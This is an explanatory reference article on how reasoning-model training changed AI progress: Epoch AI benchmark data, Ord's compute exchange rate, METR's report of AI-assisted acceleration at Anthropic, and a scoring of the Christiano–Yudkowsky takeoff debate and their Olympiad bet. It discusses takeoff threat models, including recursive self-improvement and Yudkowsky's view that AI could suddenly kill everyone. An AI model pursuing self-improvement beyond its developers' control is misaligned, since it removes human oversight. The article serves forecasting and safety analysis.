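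A tenfold gain is large for one change in method, and Epoch AI thinks it plausibly exceeds the gain from the transformer on these benchmarks. It is less unusual among techniques that developers apply after pre-training. The AI Security Institute cites elicitation methods that improved performance as much as using five to twenty times the training compute would. Reasoning training stands out more for helping on many different tests, while many earlier techniques helped on only a few.

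### Where reasoning helped least

In the same article, Epoch AI compared pairs of reasoning and non-reasoning models on every benchmark in its collection. The reasoning models did essentially no better on about 10% of the benchmarks, but scored more than five percentage points higher on most of the others.

Reasoning models showed little or no gain on some tests, including GeoBench, where models guess the latitude and longitude of a photograph, and Lech Mazur's Writing benchmark, where they write short fiction. On the practice AIME, reasoning models were far above the trend for other models. For Claude 3.7 Sonnet with its largest reasoning allowance, the compute-equivalent gain was four times as large on the practice AIME as on GPQA Diamond.

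The most likely explanation is that mathematics suits training with automatic checks, and developers have worked especially hard on it. Whether a story is engaging is much harder to check, and guessing where a photograph comes from may depend more on vision than on reasoning. Ease of checking is a useful guide to where reasoning helps, but it has exceptions. Reasoning models did notably better on VPCT, which involves images. Several of them also beat GPT-4.5 on AidanBench, a test of creative, open-ended answers, although GPT-4.5 had a reputation for good writing and was probably trained with more compute.

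The figure of 10% probably understates how much work does not benefit, because tasks that suit benchmarks also tend to suit training by reinforcement learning. Both require a quick, reliable way to mark many answers. The three metrics on which Epoch AI found an acceleration in April 2026 all concentrate on mathematics and programming.

The existing indexes for individual subjects can't show whether these fields sped up more than others. Epoch AI's *Domain-specific ECI* explains that the mathematics and software scores are rescaled to match the general index, which removes any difference in their overall pace.

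METR's tasks are tidier than most jobs in other ways too. According to METR's own list, quoted in Transformer's *Against the METR graph*, few of the tasks require a model to use a limited resource efficiently or punish a single mistake, and none involve other autonomous agents. WeirdML V2, the one metric without an acceleration, is stricter about limited resources, since a model has only five attempts to get its code right. One benchmark with a short history can't show that tight limits explain the lack of acceleration, but it is a reason not to assume that work outside mathematics and programming sped up at the same rate.

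## Was it a one-time gain or a lasting change of pace?

After o1, the record on the Epoch Capabilities Index rose more than twice as fast as the trend for non-reasoning models. That faster pace could still be temporary. If developers find a cheap new input that they can scale up quickly, progress speeds up while the input stays cheap, then returns to its old rate once the input takes up a large part of the budget. Capabilities stay above the old trend, but the gap stops growing. On a chart, this looks like a change in slope for a year or two and like a jump in level afterwards. In 2025, several forecasters thought that reinforcement learning was an input of this kind.

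### Why a small share of compute can grow so fast

According to Khatri, Madaan and colleagues (2025), in *The Art of Scaling Reinforcement Learning Compute for LLMs*, R1-Zero's reinforcement learning took only 3.75% as much compute as its pre-training. A developer starting from such a small base can multiply it several times before the total changes much. If reinforcement learning begins at 1% of pre-training, three tenfold increases have these effects:

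| Reinforcement learning, relative to pre-training | Total training compute (pre-training = 1) | Total compared with the row above |
|---|---|---|
| 1% | 1.01 | |
| 10% | 1.10 | 1.09 times |
| 100% | 2.00 | 1.8 times |
| 1,000% | 11.00 | 5.5 times |

The first increase adds almost nothing to the cost of the whole training run, while the third multiplies that cost by 5.5. After that, reinforcement learning can grow only about as fast as the total budget.

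Epoch AI's *How far can reasoning models scale* estimated in 2025 how long reasoning training could keep growing faster than total training compute. OpenAI had given o3 ten times as much reasoning training as o1 and released it four months later, while total training compute for leading models was growing only about fourfold a year. Epoch AI estimated that R1's reinforcement learning had used about $6 \times 10^{23}$ operations, while the largest training runs used more than $10^{26}$, or at least 170 times as many. If reasoning training started at R1's level and grew tenfold every three to five months, it would catch up with the largest runs in about 8 to 15 months. Epoch AI expected it to catch up by 2026, after which progress in reasoning models might slow.

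In January 2025, Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, wrote that spending \$1 million instead of \$0.1 million on the reinforcement learning stage was enough for huge gains, and that companies were working quickly to raise their spending on it to hundreds of millions and billions of dollars.

Epoch AI acknowledged that the argument was not conclusive. Developers might run out of suitable problems before they ran out of chips, or spend much of their compute on experiments to find which problems and rewards work. But if better data and algorithms had caused most of the gains so far, progress could stay fast even after compute growth slowed.

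A forecast from early 2026 applied the argument to METR's time horizons, which had recently been doubling about every three and a half months instead of every seven. Its author expected growth to slow in 2026 and return fully to the seven-month pace in 2027, as reinforcement learning took up a sizeable share of compute. Two years at the faster pace give almost seven doublings, compared with about three and a half at the slower one. Even after the slowdown, horizons would stay about ten times as long as on the old schedule, a lead of two years.

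### Ord's exchange rate

The Oxford philosopher Toby Ord made a more detailed case for a slowdown in *How Well Does Reinforcement Learning Scale?*, which compares the gains from training compute and inference compute. His main evidence is the pair of plots in OpenAI's o1 announcement. The compute axes have no numbers, but Ord judged that each covers roughly a hundredfold increase. Over that range, more inference compute raised accuracy on AIME from about 20% to 80%, while more reinforcement learning raised it from about 33% to 66%.

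A tenfold increase in compute therefore added about 30 points when OpenAI used it for inference and about 16 when it used it for training, so the same improvement takes about twice as many tenfold increases in training. Matching the gain from 100 times the inference compute would take about 10,000 times the reinforcement learning compute, and ten times the reinforcement learning compute would add only as much as about three times the inference compute.

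In a plot from OpenAI's launch of o3, accuracy on a version of AIME rose from about 26% to 88% as reinforcement learning increased 10,000-fold, again about 16 points per tenfold increase. On another chart, o1 needed roughly three times as many tokens as o3 to reach the same score, which matches the exchange rate for a model with a tenth of the reinforcement learning. Ord found a similar threefold gap between o3 and GPT-5 on software bugs and science questions, but this comparison is weaker because OpenAI has not disclosed how much reinforcement learning GPT-5 received.

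Even at this poor rate of return, scaling up reinforcement learning was worthwhile at first. If o3's extra training raised total training compute from 1.01 to 1.1 times that of pre-training, OpenAI used about 9% more compute once and avoided using three times as many tokens on every hard question. This advantage ends when reinforcement learning uses as much compute as pre-training. In July 2025, xAI showed a chart that suggested Grok 4 had reached that point. Ord thought the other leading companies were probably not far behind, and that one further tenfold increase might be the last possible without greatly increasing total training compute.

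He also estimated that an improvement as large as the one from GPT-3 to GPT-4 would take about a million times as much reinforcement learning, far beyond any foreseeable budget. Most further gains from this method would have to come from longer chains of thought. Unlike a training run, which companies pay for once, a longer chain of thought adds to the cost every time someone uses the model.

### What Ord's critics said

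Epoch AI's *How persistent is the inference cost burden?* (2026) accepts part of this. When a model can already solve a task with enough inference compute, providing that compute is often cheaper than training the model further. Harder tasks also tend to need more steps, which makes their answers longer and more expensive.

Its first objection is that the cost falls quickly. In April 2025, o4-mini used about 43 million output tokens to score about 27% on FrontierMath, Epoch AI's set of very hard mathematics problems. That December, GPT-5.2 did the same with about 5 million. GPT-5.2's tokens cost more, but the total price still fell to about a third in eight months. Epoch AI roughly estimates that the cost of a given level of capability falls five- to tenfold a year. At the tenfold rate, a task that costs \$50,000 when a model first manages it would cost \$500 two years later.

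The fall in cost is stronger evidence against the claim that inference costs are a persistent burden than against the claim that progress at the frontier will slow, because anyone who wants the best available results still has to pay the high initial price. Epoch AI also warns that benchmarks may exaggerate the fall, because small models distilled from larger ones tend to do better on benchmarks than in other work.

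The second objection is that the exchange rate is rough, because it rests on a few points read from charts without numbers. Ord's readings give 33 points for each hundredfold increase, so reinforcement learning would need about a 4,000-fold increase to add 60 points, not the 10,000-fold he gets by rounding to half the slope. Better algorithms could also change the slope. OpenAI had little reason to make reinforcement learning efficient while it was a tiny part of its costs, and Epoch AI thinks developers have probably improved its efficiency considerably since.

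Epoch AI agrees with much of Ord's analysis but points out another limit to the exchange rate. More reinforcement learning can enable a model to do tasks that it could not do before with any amount of inference compute.

### A curve with a ceiling

Outside OpenAI, the largest public test of how reinforcement learning scales comes from Khatri and colleagues, who worked at Meta and several universities. They used more than 400,000 GPU-hours (one GPU-hour is one specialised chip running for an hour), mostly to train a model with 8 billion parameters on mathematics. Every 100 training steps, they tested the model on 1,000 problems that they had kept out of its training. They found that its progress followed an S-shaped curve:

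$$R_C - R_0 = \frac{A - R_0}{1 + (C_{\text{mid}}/C)^B}$$

Here $R_C$ is the share of answers that are correct after training with compute $C$, and $R_0$ is the share at the start. $A$ is the ceiling that $R_C$ approaches as $C$ grows. $C_{\text{mid}}$ is the compute at which the model has made half of its eventual gain, and $B$ sets how steeply the curve rises.

A model might start at 20%, have a ceiling of 60% and reach its halfway point after 1,000 GPU-hours, with $B$ equal to 2. It would score 28% after 500 hours, 40% after 1,000 and 52% after 2,000, so each doubling would add 12 points. The next two doublings would take it only to 58% and 59%. On a logarithmic axis, the first three scores lie on a straight line, so a reader couldn't tell from them that the ceiling is close. The lines in OpenAI's plots could also be the middle of such a curve, as Ord assumes.

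Khatri and colleagues tested whether the early part of a run could predict the rest. They combined the best techniques they had found into a method called ScaleRL, fitted the curve to the first 50,000 GPU-hours of one run, then continued the run to 100,000. The results stayed close to the prediction. Predicting from a fitted curve also worked for a larger model from Meta's Llama 4 family.

The formula's ceiling applies to one model trained on one set of problems, and it moved when the researchers changed their methods, so it doesn't by itself show that reasoning training is a one-time gain. In one comparison, calculating the model's final layer at higher numerical precision raised the ceiling from 52% to 61%. Allowing longer answers slowed early progress but also raised the ceiling. The larger model had a much higher ceiling too, and surpassed the small model's performance with a sixth of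 the reinforcement learning compute. Many other choices mainly changed how quickly a model approached its ceiling.

A company that improves its base model and its methods can therefore move to a new curve before the old one levels off. This makes the compute-share argument less decisive, since it is based only on growth in compute. However, the held-out problems came from the same collection as the training problems, so the study provides little evidence about where performance would level off on unfamiliar kinds of work.

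The shape of the curve is also less certain than one successful prediction suggests. *How RL Reshapes LLM Reasoning* (Cheng, Huang and colleagues, 2026) gives theoretical reasons why either an S-curve or a straight line on a logarithmic axis could approximate performance during such training. In the paper's tests, how well the fitted curves predicted later performance depended on the training problems and the subject tested.

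They attribute the gains largely to changes in which strategies a model chooses. On 240 questions, the average number of distinct strategies in a sample of answers fell from 3.24 before training to 2.66 after. A model that already picks a working strategy almost every time has little left to gain from better selection, which would help explain why the gains from training on a fixed set of problems level off.

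### Did progress slow in 2026?

Companies disclose too little to show whether reasoning compute converged with total compute when Epoch AI expected it to. We can check whether scores slowed. These are the rises in the ECI record since the first reasoning models, calculated from Epoch AI's September 2026 data:

| Period | Record at the start and end | Points a year |
|---|---|---|
| September 2024 to April 2025 | 136.6 (o1-mini) to 147.1 (o3) | 17.6 |
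| April to December 2025 | 147.1 (o3) to 155.1 (GPT-5.2 Pro) | 12.2 |
| December 2025 to June 2026 | 155.1 (GPT-5.2 Pro) to 162.5 (Claude Fable 5) | 15.0 |

Progress was slower in the middle of the series, but these scores are uncertain by two or three points either way, which could explain much of the slowdown. There is no sign of a return to the 6 points a year of non-reasoning models. In September 2026, Epoch AI scored GPT-6 Astra at 167, which is 17 points above GPT-5's score thirteen months earlier, or about 16 points a year.

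The record had risen again by November, when Globaia, a site that charts Epoch AI's data, listed Claude Fable 5.2 at 174. That is 24 points above GPT-5 after fifteen months, or about 19 a year. At 14 points a year, the record would have been between 167 and 168, so the new model was almost six months ahead of that trend. But this is only one model, and Epoch AI recalculates the whole index as it adds tests and models. GPT-4, for example, scored 126 in the September data and 122 in the version Globaia used. The record may have begun to rise faster, but it is too early to tell.

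METR's time horizon estimates can't show whether the predicted slowdown happened. By April 2026, the longest horizon was about 17 hours, and METR considers estimates above 16 hours unreliable with its current tasks. Seven months later, the horizon would be about 68 hours if it had kept doubling every three and a half months, or about 34 hours if the doubling time had lengthened to seven months. Both are well beyond what the tasks can measure, and the forecast did not expect the slowdown to be complete until 2027.

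### A second acceleration at Anthropic

The strongest evidence that progress sped up again comes from Anthropic. METR examined the company's internal data and interviewed its staff between August and October 2026. According to Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026), METR reported on 5 November that Anthropic was improving its models on well-defined tasks about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025. METR thought the true figure could be as low as 1.3 times or as high as 3.

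According to Globaia, Anthropic's models gained about 15 points a year on the company's own version of the ECI before October 2025 and about 29 a year afterwards, a ratio of 1.9 (95% interval 1.5 to 2.8). The earlier period already includes the arrival of reasoning models, and its pace is close to the 14 points a year that Epoch AI measured for these models on its own index. METR's estimate therefore describes a further speed-up, beyond the one in 2024.

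The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?* quotes METR as "confident" that faster growth in training compute had not caused the speed-up. METR roughly guessed that AI use in research accounted for about 80% of the speed-up by October. Anthropic staff told METR that AI mainly assisted researchers and made few fully autonomous contributions. They also rated themselves about 12 times as productive with the company's best internal model, but METR treated these informal answers as very weak evidence, since faster individual work doesn't speed up a whole company by the same amount.

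Part of the apparent acceleration may have come from Anthropic catching up with its competitors. In Epoch AI's data, Anthropic's best model scored 150.0 in November 2025, when the overall record was 153.1. By June 2026, Anthropic had taken the lead with Claude Fable 5, which scored 12.5 points above the company's November best and 9.4 above the November record. When METR added other companies' models to its analysis, the estimated speed-up fell from 1.9 to 1.4 times. METR did not treat the lower figure as clearly better, because other companies may have tuned their earlier models more closely to these benchmarks.

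METR also advised caution because the index covers tasks that are easy to check and because progress in the earlier period may have been unusually slow. Anthropic also removed from the public report most of the evidence that METR had found most informative. Sam McCandlish, an Anthropic co-founder, wrote in a statement reproduced in ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026) that publishing it would have given others "a roadmap" for going faster. He accepted that removing it made METR's work harder to check.

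The second acceleration could also be a one-time gain. The blogger thezvi writes in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* that Anthropic's public models alone could be explained by a single jump at Claude Mythos, its large model of spring 2026, with no other change of pace. (RSI is recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems build better AI systems.) He thinks the scores of newer, unreleased models rule that out. Globaia cites other commentators who think the evidence still fits a one-time jump from a larger training run. If the present pace holds, progress in 2027 will equal about two years at the earlier rate. If AI keeps speeding up its own development, one group of forecasters expects four to five years' worth.

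### What kept the pace up

Progress on the ECI had not returned to its old pace by November 2026. That counts against the forecasts that it would, but it doesn't show that reasoning training kept producing the same gains. The benefit of rapidly growing reinforcement learning compute may have faded while other improvements took its place.

One of these is the base model. Developers kept increasing total training compute, and the ScaleRL experiments suggest that a larger model gains more from the same kind of reinforcement learning. If a company improves the base model and the reasoning training together, the share of the gain credited to each depends on which is counted first.

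The uses of reinforcement learning also changed. Epoch AI says much of the effort since o1 and o3 has gone into new areas beyond mathematics and coding. Developers now also use reinforcement learning to train agents, which take many actions with tools instead of writing a single answer. Agent training grew out of reasoning training, but getting better at operating software is a different kind of gain from reasoning better about a mathematics problem.

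Gains from AI-assisted research are even harder to attribute. By Anthropic's ratings, Claude led 1% of the company's AI research and development work in March 2026 and 26% in August, with people approving the results. Reasoning training probably helped make Claude useful for this work, so it may have contributed indirectly to improvements that researchers made with Claude's help, even those unrelated to chains of thought.

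The slower trend for non-reasoning models can't show how good a model built with the chips, data and research tools of 2026 would be without being trained to reason, because the trend in Epoch AI's data ends with GPT-4.5 in February 2025. A better comparison would be to train a 2026 base model with only as much reinforcement learning as o1 received, and to give a 2024 base model the full training of 2026. Only the leading companies have the models and training methods to try this.

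## How should takeoff predictions be scored on this episode?

A fair score has to start from what each side of the takeoff debate predicted before o1, because both sides can now find a chart of reasoning models that supports their view. The best record of those predictions is a series of written conversations from autumn 2021 between Paul Christiano, an AI safety researcher who expects a mostly gradual takeoff, and Eliezer Yudkowsky, a founder of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, who expects an abrupt one.

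### What Christiano and Yudkowsky predicted

In a 2018 essay, Christiano proposed a test based on world output, the value of everything the world's economy produces. He predicted that output would double over some four-year period before it first doubled within a single year. *Yudkowsky Contra Christiano On AI Takeoff Speeds*, a summary of the debate, adds that he expected an eight-year doubling before a two-year one. World output now doubles about every 25 years, growing 2.8% a year. Doubling in four years requires growth of 19% a year. If Christiano is right, people will see several years of extraordinary growth before AI transforms the world completely.

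He reasoned that before anyone builds an incredibly intelligent AI, someone will probably build a slightly worse one that has almost as large an effect. He still gave a fast takeoff about a one-in-three chance.

In Yudkowsky and Christiano (2021), a transcript of their discussion of the essay, Yudkowsky predicted that the four-year doubling would not come first. He expected growth to stay at around 5% a year until AI suddenly killed everyone. He agreed that the final system would have precursors, but not that their effects would be proportionate. One of his examples was AlphaGo, the DeepMind program that beat the best human Go players. He argued that it added little to existing AI technology, yet broke the trend in how well computers played Go. He also pointed out that the first nuclear reactor was almost critical an hour before it became critical, but that being almost critical had little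 practical benefit.

Yudkowsky wrote that whatever happened, someone could look back and find earlier systems that foreshadowed the last one. People can always call some step in the process continuous. The summary illustrates this with an AI whose IQ, which people can measure only vaguely, triples every year. When it goes from 5 to 15, the result is a paper in a minor journal. The year it goes from 66 to 200, society changes completely, and people only later find the metric that shows the same growth rate in both years.

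This reply makes it harder to score either man. If an abrupt takeoff can have precursors, finding them doesn't refute Yudkowsky. But a view that fits any history of precursors gets little support from any particular one.

They also disagreed about how much a new method shows up on a graph. In another of the conversations, with Cotra and Yudkowsky, Christiano said Yudkowsky was overestimating AlphaGo's jump. He asked whether Yudkowsky expected a noticeable jump in the strength of chess programs when they began to use neural networks to judge positions. The same question applies to reasoning models, which are much more general systems.

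### Why gradualists can claim it

Almost every part of a reasoning model had been published before September 2024, and once developers had the method, accuracy rose steadily with compute. One commenter on the forum LessWrong called reasoning models arguably the largest publicly known breakthrough of the previous year and a half, but also "very continuous". The commenter also said that OpenAI had a prototype by November 2023. If so, the method took at least ten months to go from a prototype to a preview release.

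The general argument is that the first version of a new idea is usually poor and improves on existing methods only a little. Someone then makes a better version, and companies try it on small models before they risk a large training run. Testing on small models first can also make progress less smooth, because large runs happen only occasionally.

The same commenter still gave about a 10% chance that an algorithmic breakthrough lasting around a month would take AI from well below "very powerful" to that level. They gave about 40% to a milder possibility, in which very powerful AI emerges after a method less than a year old has made progress much faster for a while. So someone can see reasoning models as continuous progress and still expect new methods to matter a lot.

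Gradualists have another argument, about what happens after a breakthrough. A 2024 post, *CoT scaling implies slower takeoff speeds*, argued that expensive chains of thought should slow takeoff. If a model needs a lot of inference compute to do its best work, its developer can't immediately run millions of copies at that level. *Scaling inference* makes a similar point about the "deployment overhang", the computing power available to run a new model as soon as training ends. It estimates that leading models will cost about a thousand times more to deploy than people had expected, which reduces the near-term risk from very fast AI or from large numbers of copies working together.

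There are two problems with this. First, inference gets cheaper. If the cost of a given capability falls five- to tenfold a year, as Epoch AI has roughly estimated, a thousandfold increase disappears in three to four years. The second problem is speed, which came up in the discussion under the 2024 post. A large model can write about 100 tokens a second, all day, which makes it 300 times faster than someone who thinks at the equivalent of one token a second for eight hours a day. A problem that takes this person a month would take the model about two and a half hours, if the model can solve it at all. High costs limit how many problems a company can work on at once, but not how fast the model works on each one.

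*Scaling inference* predicts AGI at about the same time as before, or perhaps a year sooner. So its argument is about what happens just after a capable model arrives, and o1 is only a small test of it.

### Why it can count as a jump

Suppose a forecaster in the summer of 2024 had extended the trend in the best models' scores on Epoch AI's index. Once o1-mini came out, within three months, the forecast would have been about one or two years behind, and the error would then have grown. Chollet called o3's result on ARC-AGI-1 a step-function increase. The published precursors had given little hint of how large the change would be.

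The history of the method fits Yudkowsky's account of AlphaGo quite well. Epoch AI's *The promise of reasoning models* says researchers had long suspected that reinforcement learning could be the key to better reasoning in language models. Yet attempts with related techniques, such as the tree search that AlphaGo used, had brought only modest success, so knowing that reinforcement learning mattered was not enough to predict when it would work.

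*Teaching AI to reason* suggests why a method might fail for years and then succeed quickly. If each step of a chain of thought is too unreliable, the chain almost never reaches a correct answer, and training has nothing to reinforce. Suppose a problem takes 20 steps and the model makes 16 attempts, as R1-Zero did in training. If each step is right 80% of the time, the chance of at least one correct chain is about 17%. At 90%, it is about 87%. A modest, gradual improvement in the base model can therefore make a training method that mostly failed start to work most of the time.

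The essay oversimplifies the change, however. Uesato and colleagues had already made this kind of training work on grade-school problems in 2022, although the essay says it did not seem to work before 2023. The threshold is also less sharp than the calculation suggests, because real training sets mix easy and hard problems, and a model learns from the easy ones first.

Chain-of-thought prompting may be a better example for Yudkowsky than o1. When he argued that a small change had turned chimpanzee-like brains into human ones, Christiano replied that evolution had not been trying to produce technology. Companies will be trying to make AI useful, Christiano argued, so if a trivial change would make a product ten times better, they will already have made it. Chain-of-thought prompting is evidence against this, because in 2022 adding a single sentence to the prompt nearly quadrupled a model's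 score on grade-school mathematics.

Christiano can answer that his expectation applies to crowded fields, and that few people were then trying to improve language models at mathematics. This defence is fair, but it weakens the prediction, because a field that is crowded overall can still include problems that few people work on.

The episode supports critics of smooth extrapolation more than it supports Yudkowsky's particular account of takeoff, and it does not show that he predicted o1. His claim was about AI's effect on the world, not mainly about benchmark scores, and o1 did not change the world abruptly.

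### Why it may settle nothing

Both men were arguing about AI far more capable than o1. An important part of Yudkowsky's case is that AI will eventually improve itself, which he says is unlike anything humans have experienced. Neither o1 nor R1 improved itself. Someone who expects a sharp break at that point can see smooth or slightly bumpy progress in 2024 and change their view very little.

Christiano's test also can't be scored yet, because world output has not doubled in four years or in one. Some LessWrong writers expect him to lose, because AI's capabilities are growing much faster than its contribution to the economy. If that continues, AI could become extremely powerful before it has a large effect on output, regardless of how benchmark scores change over time. Yudkowsky could not collect if he won, because he expects that nobody would be left alive.

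The formal version of this argument uses probabilities. Suppose Yudkowsky's view gave an event the probability $P_Y$ and Christiano's gave it $P_C$. If the event happens, Yudkowsky's credit, in bits, is

$$\log_2 \frac{P_Y}{P_C}$$

If both men gave an event the same probability, neither earns credit for it, however dramatic it was. Neither man had published a probability that a new way of training language models would put progress a year or two ahead of trend, so any number we assign to them now is a reconstruction.

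I don't think this justifies refusing to keep score, however.

Christiano said in advance that one result from well before takeoff would change his estimate, and that result has since occurred. If nothing before takeoff counted, the scores would also come too late to use.

### The Olympiad bet

The International Mathematical Olympiad (IMO) sets six problems worth seven points each, in two sessions of four and a half hours. In November 2021 Christiano first guessed that an AI gold medal was significantly more than five years away. After looking at past problems and medal thresholds, he decided that an early gold was more likely than he had thought. He published the final numbers in *IMO challenge bet with Eliezer* in February 2022. He gave an 8% chance that an AI built before the contest would win gold at an IMO from 2022 to 2025, and Yudkowsky gave at least 16%. Christiano also gave a 4%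 chance that an AI would solve the hardest problem, which he defined by a rule that usually picked problem 6.

If Yudkowsky's probability is taken as exactly 16%, the formula above gives him $\log_2(0.16/0.08) = 1$ bit for a gold medal, and gives Christiano $\log_2(0.92/0.84)$, or about an eighth of a bit, for no gold medal. One bit would lead someone who had trusted both men equally to trust Yudkowsky twice as much as Christiano.

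The bet was unlikely to settle much. Even if 16% was the right probability, Yudkowsky's expected gain was only about 0.05 bits, because he would usually lose a little and occasionally win a lot. It would take around 20 such bets to gain one bit on average.

In July 2025 OpenAI announced that an experimental reasoning model had solved five of the six International Mathematical Olympiad (IMO) problems, scoring 35 points out of 42, exactly the threshold for gold. Willison (2025), in *Advanced version of Gemini with Deep Think officially achieves gold-medal standard*, reported that Google's model had solved the same five problems and received the same score. Official IMO graders marked Google's answers, while former medallists marked OpenAI's. Willison quotes an OpenAI researcher as saying that o1 had thought for seconds and the new model for hours, and that the result was "a surprise even to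 many researchers at OpenAI".

Manifold's prediction market *Will an AI get gold on any International Math Olympiad* reproduces the rules Christiano had written for judging the bet. The system had to be fixed before the contest and keep to the human time limits. It could generate many candidate proofs but had to choose one to submit, and only complete solutions counted. He would accept a company's own marking if it looked defensible. The market stood at 45% shortly before the contest and rose to 93% after OpenAI's announcement. It then resolved to "yes", with Christiano's confirmation.

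Yudkowsky therefore won on the gold-medal prediction. Christiano's low estimate for the hardest problem fit the outcome, since neither company's model solved problem 6 in 2025. Google's specialised system AlphaProof had solved problem 6 of the 2024 contest, but it took longer than the rules allowed. Christiano earns no credit against Yudkowsky on the hardest problem, because Yudkowsky gave no probability for it.

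Epoch AI's *We didn’t learn much from the IMO* (2025) argues that the medal showed little because the set of problems was unusual. Evan Chen, who coaches the US team, gave difficulty ratings of 5 to 25 to the five problems that the models solved. He rated the sixth 50, a level he had given only two other IMO problems since 2000. Google's Deep Think had already solved a problem rated 30 from a US contest, and AlphaProof had solved a problem rated 40. The 2025 IMO had no problems that could show whether the models' ability lay between "medium" and "brutal".

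Epoch AI does see progress in reliability. Each model had one submission and produced five long proofs without a logical gap, in a form that no program can check automatically. Epoch AI's *What will the IMO tell us about AI math capabilities* had pointed out before the contest that the baseline was already high, so this deflating account was not invented afterward to explain away the medal.

In a typical year, two of the six problems are hard. A model that could solve only the four easy and medium ones would score 28, which is enough for gold in some years but not in others. Yudkowsky still deserves credit even if the problems were favorable, because Christiano had allowed for an easy year when he chose 8%, and the bet gave AI four chances.

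He was surprised partly by how the models did it. Shortly before the 2025 contest, he explained that his main worry had been that a more traditional theorem prover would win in a year with a low threshold. Instead, language models won by writing proofs in ordinary mathematical prose, in a year when the threshold was 35. He also said that public progress in mathematics had been near the 90th percentile of what he had expected.

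In 2022 Christiano planned to raise his probability of a hard takeoff from 30% to 50% if AI won gold. That is a shift of about 1.2 bits, a little more than the credit he offered Yudkowsky. He reasoned that a win would suggest progress depends more on where people put their engineering effort and less on the slow, smooth scaling of machine learning. He planned a somewhat smaller change if AI won without solving the hardest problems, which is what happened.

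He also listed limits on what the bet could test. There was almost no earlier trend to extrapolate, and theorem proving had attracted little investment and mattered little to the economy. A surprise there is weaker evidence about crowded and valuable fields. One reader thought a win should make people trust Yudkowsky only about 1.05 times as much, not twice, since neither man had studied the question closely. Christiano agreed that it would be reasonable not to update very much. Half a bit or less seems a fair weight for the medal, even though the agreed formula gives one bit.

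### How forecasts made after o1 turned out

If reasoning models had made progress generally unpredictable, forecasts made after o1 should have failed too. One test is an AI Digest survey from around the turn of 2025, in which 421 people predicted several measures for the end of 2025. Epoch AI later compared the median answers with the results. The scores before o3 were public when the survey opened, and OpenAI announced o3 while the survey was running.

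| Benchmark | Before o3 | After o3 | Median forecast | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| RE-Bench (machine-learning research tasks) | 0.60 | 0.61 | 1.1 | 1.13 |
| SWE-bench Verified (software bugs) | 55.0% | 71.7% | 88% | 80.9% |
| Cybench (cybersecurity contests) | 35% | not given | 62% | 82% |
| OSWorld (using a computer) | 24.5% | not given | 60% | 72.6% |
| FrontierMath (very hard mathematics) | 2.0% | 24% | 40% | 40.7% |

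The forecasters were almost exactly right on two benchmarks and too low on two. They were too high on software bugs, where some had argued that reasoning models would be especially good. Overall, they were far more accurate than forecasters had been on MATH in 2021.

But o3 alone accounts for 57% of the year's rise on FrontierMath and 64% of the rise on SWE-bench Verified, so people who answered the survey late may have already known about much of the change they were predicting. The RE-Bench forecast is a clearer success, because o3 had barely raised the top score there and it still nearly doubled, as predicted.

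The forecasters were not typical of the public either. Half of them expected machines to outperform people at every task by 2030. They predicted the benchmarks about as well as the forecasters who gave later dates, so the results don't favour either group's broader view.

The biggest error was in forecasting revenue. The median forecast for the combined annualised revenue of OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI was \$16 billion, and the actual figure was \$30.4 billion. The survey had given an outdated starting figure, but Epoch AI estimates that even with a corrected one, growth at the top of the range people expected would have brought revenue to only \$19.2 billion. Christiano expects AI to have large economic effects before it becomes extremely powerful, so this underestimate slightly favours his view. But the revenue is still a tiny fraction of world output, far too small to test his prediction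 about doublings.

Forecasts about the Olympiad had also moved. In March 2025, the median forecast on Metaculus' question *When will a publicly-available LLM achieve gold on the International Math Olympiad* was November 2025, though only 15 people had answered. The models that won gold in July were not yet public, so the medal did not resolve that question. Still, by March 2025, a result that Christiano had given an 8% chance in 2022 was close to what informed people expected.

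### Scoring four claims separately

This reference proposes scoring the episode on four separate claims, because a single verdict would mix predictions that can fail independently. For each claim, the better score goes to the view that made the actual outcome more likely. Neither Christiano nor Yudkowsky has endorsed this scheme. The expectations in the table are inferred from their arguments and are less precise than the probabilities in a real bet.

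| Claim | What gradualism leads one to expect | What jumpiness leads one to expect |
|---|---|---|
| Size of the single step | A new method adds a modest amount at first | A new method can add many years' progress at once |
| Change of rate | The pace changes gradually, with warning | The pace can change sharply when a method starts to work |
| Foreseeability | Trends and precursors give useful forecasts | Precursors are easy to recognise only afterwards |
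| Length of the leader's advantage | Competitors catch up quickly | One developer can get far ahead |

The size of the step favours Christiano, but only slightly. On the broadest index, o1-mini was at most a couple of years ahead of trend, and on time horizons o1-preview was not ahead. Suppose that in 2021 a gradualist had given a 90% chance that the next new method would add less than three years' progress at once, and someone who shared Yudkowsky's view had given 75%. The gradualist would score about a quarter of a bit higher. The two probabilities can't reasonably be much further apart, because Yudkowsky expected AI to have its most abrupt effects later. The step is much larger on ARC-AGI-1, but that benchmark had become known for being hard for language models, so choosing it afterwards would bias the score.

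The evidence on the change of rate very slightly favours Yudkowsky. The pace on Epoch AI's index roughly doubled, and forecasters who had drawn straight lines through earlier scores missed it. In 2021 Christiano said he would predict theorem proving by drawing roughly straight lines through the available metrics, so the miss counts against his method. It hardly counts against his view of takeoff, which requires growth to speed up well before AI becomes extremely powerful. The evidence for Yudkowsky is also limited because the timing of the bend is unclear and a smoothly accelerating curve fits much of the data about as well as a sudden change.

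Yudkowsky does best on foreseeability. Researchers could see which way the field was going, but most did not foresee how far the new training would take it, and he was closer on the Olympiad. His credit is limited because forecasts became fairly accurate again within months of o1, at least on benchmarks, and because most of the revision in expectations about the Olympiad happened before reasoning models existed. In one set of crowd forecasts, the median date for an AI gold medal moved from 2043 to 2029 between July 2021 and July 2022, and then only to 2026 by July 2024. Overall, foreseeability provides perhaps half a bit of evidence in Yudkowsky's favor. That already includes the Olympiad bet, so scoring the bet separately would count the same surprise twice.

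The length of the lead favours Christiano. Lead length matters for takeoff because a very long lead could let one developer decide what happens to everyone else, while a short one leaves many companies and governments involved. According to The Decoder's *GPT-4's dominance lasted a year*, o1 held the top place on Epoch AI's index for just over three months. That was the second-longest lead in the series, but less than a third as long as GPT-4's. After Claude 3 Opus overtook GPT-4 in early 2024, the lead changed hands 17 times, and a model typically kept it for about seven weeks. DeepSeek needed only about four months to come close to o1.

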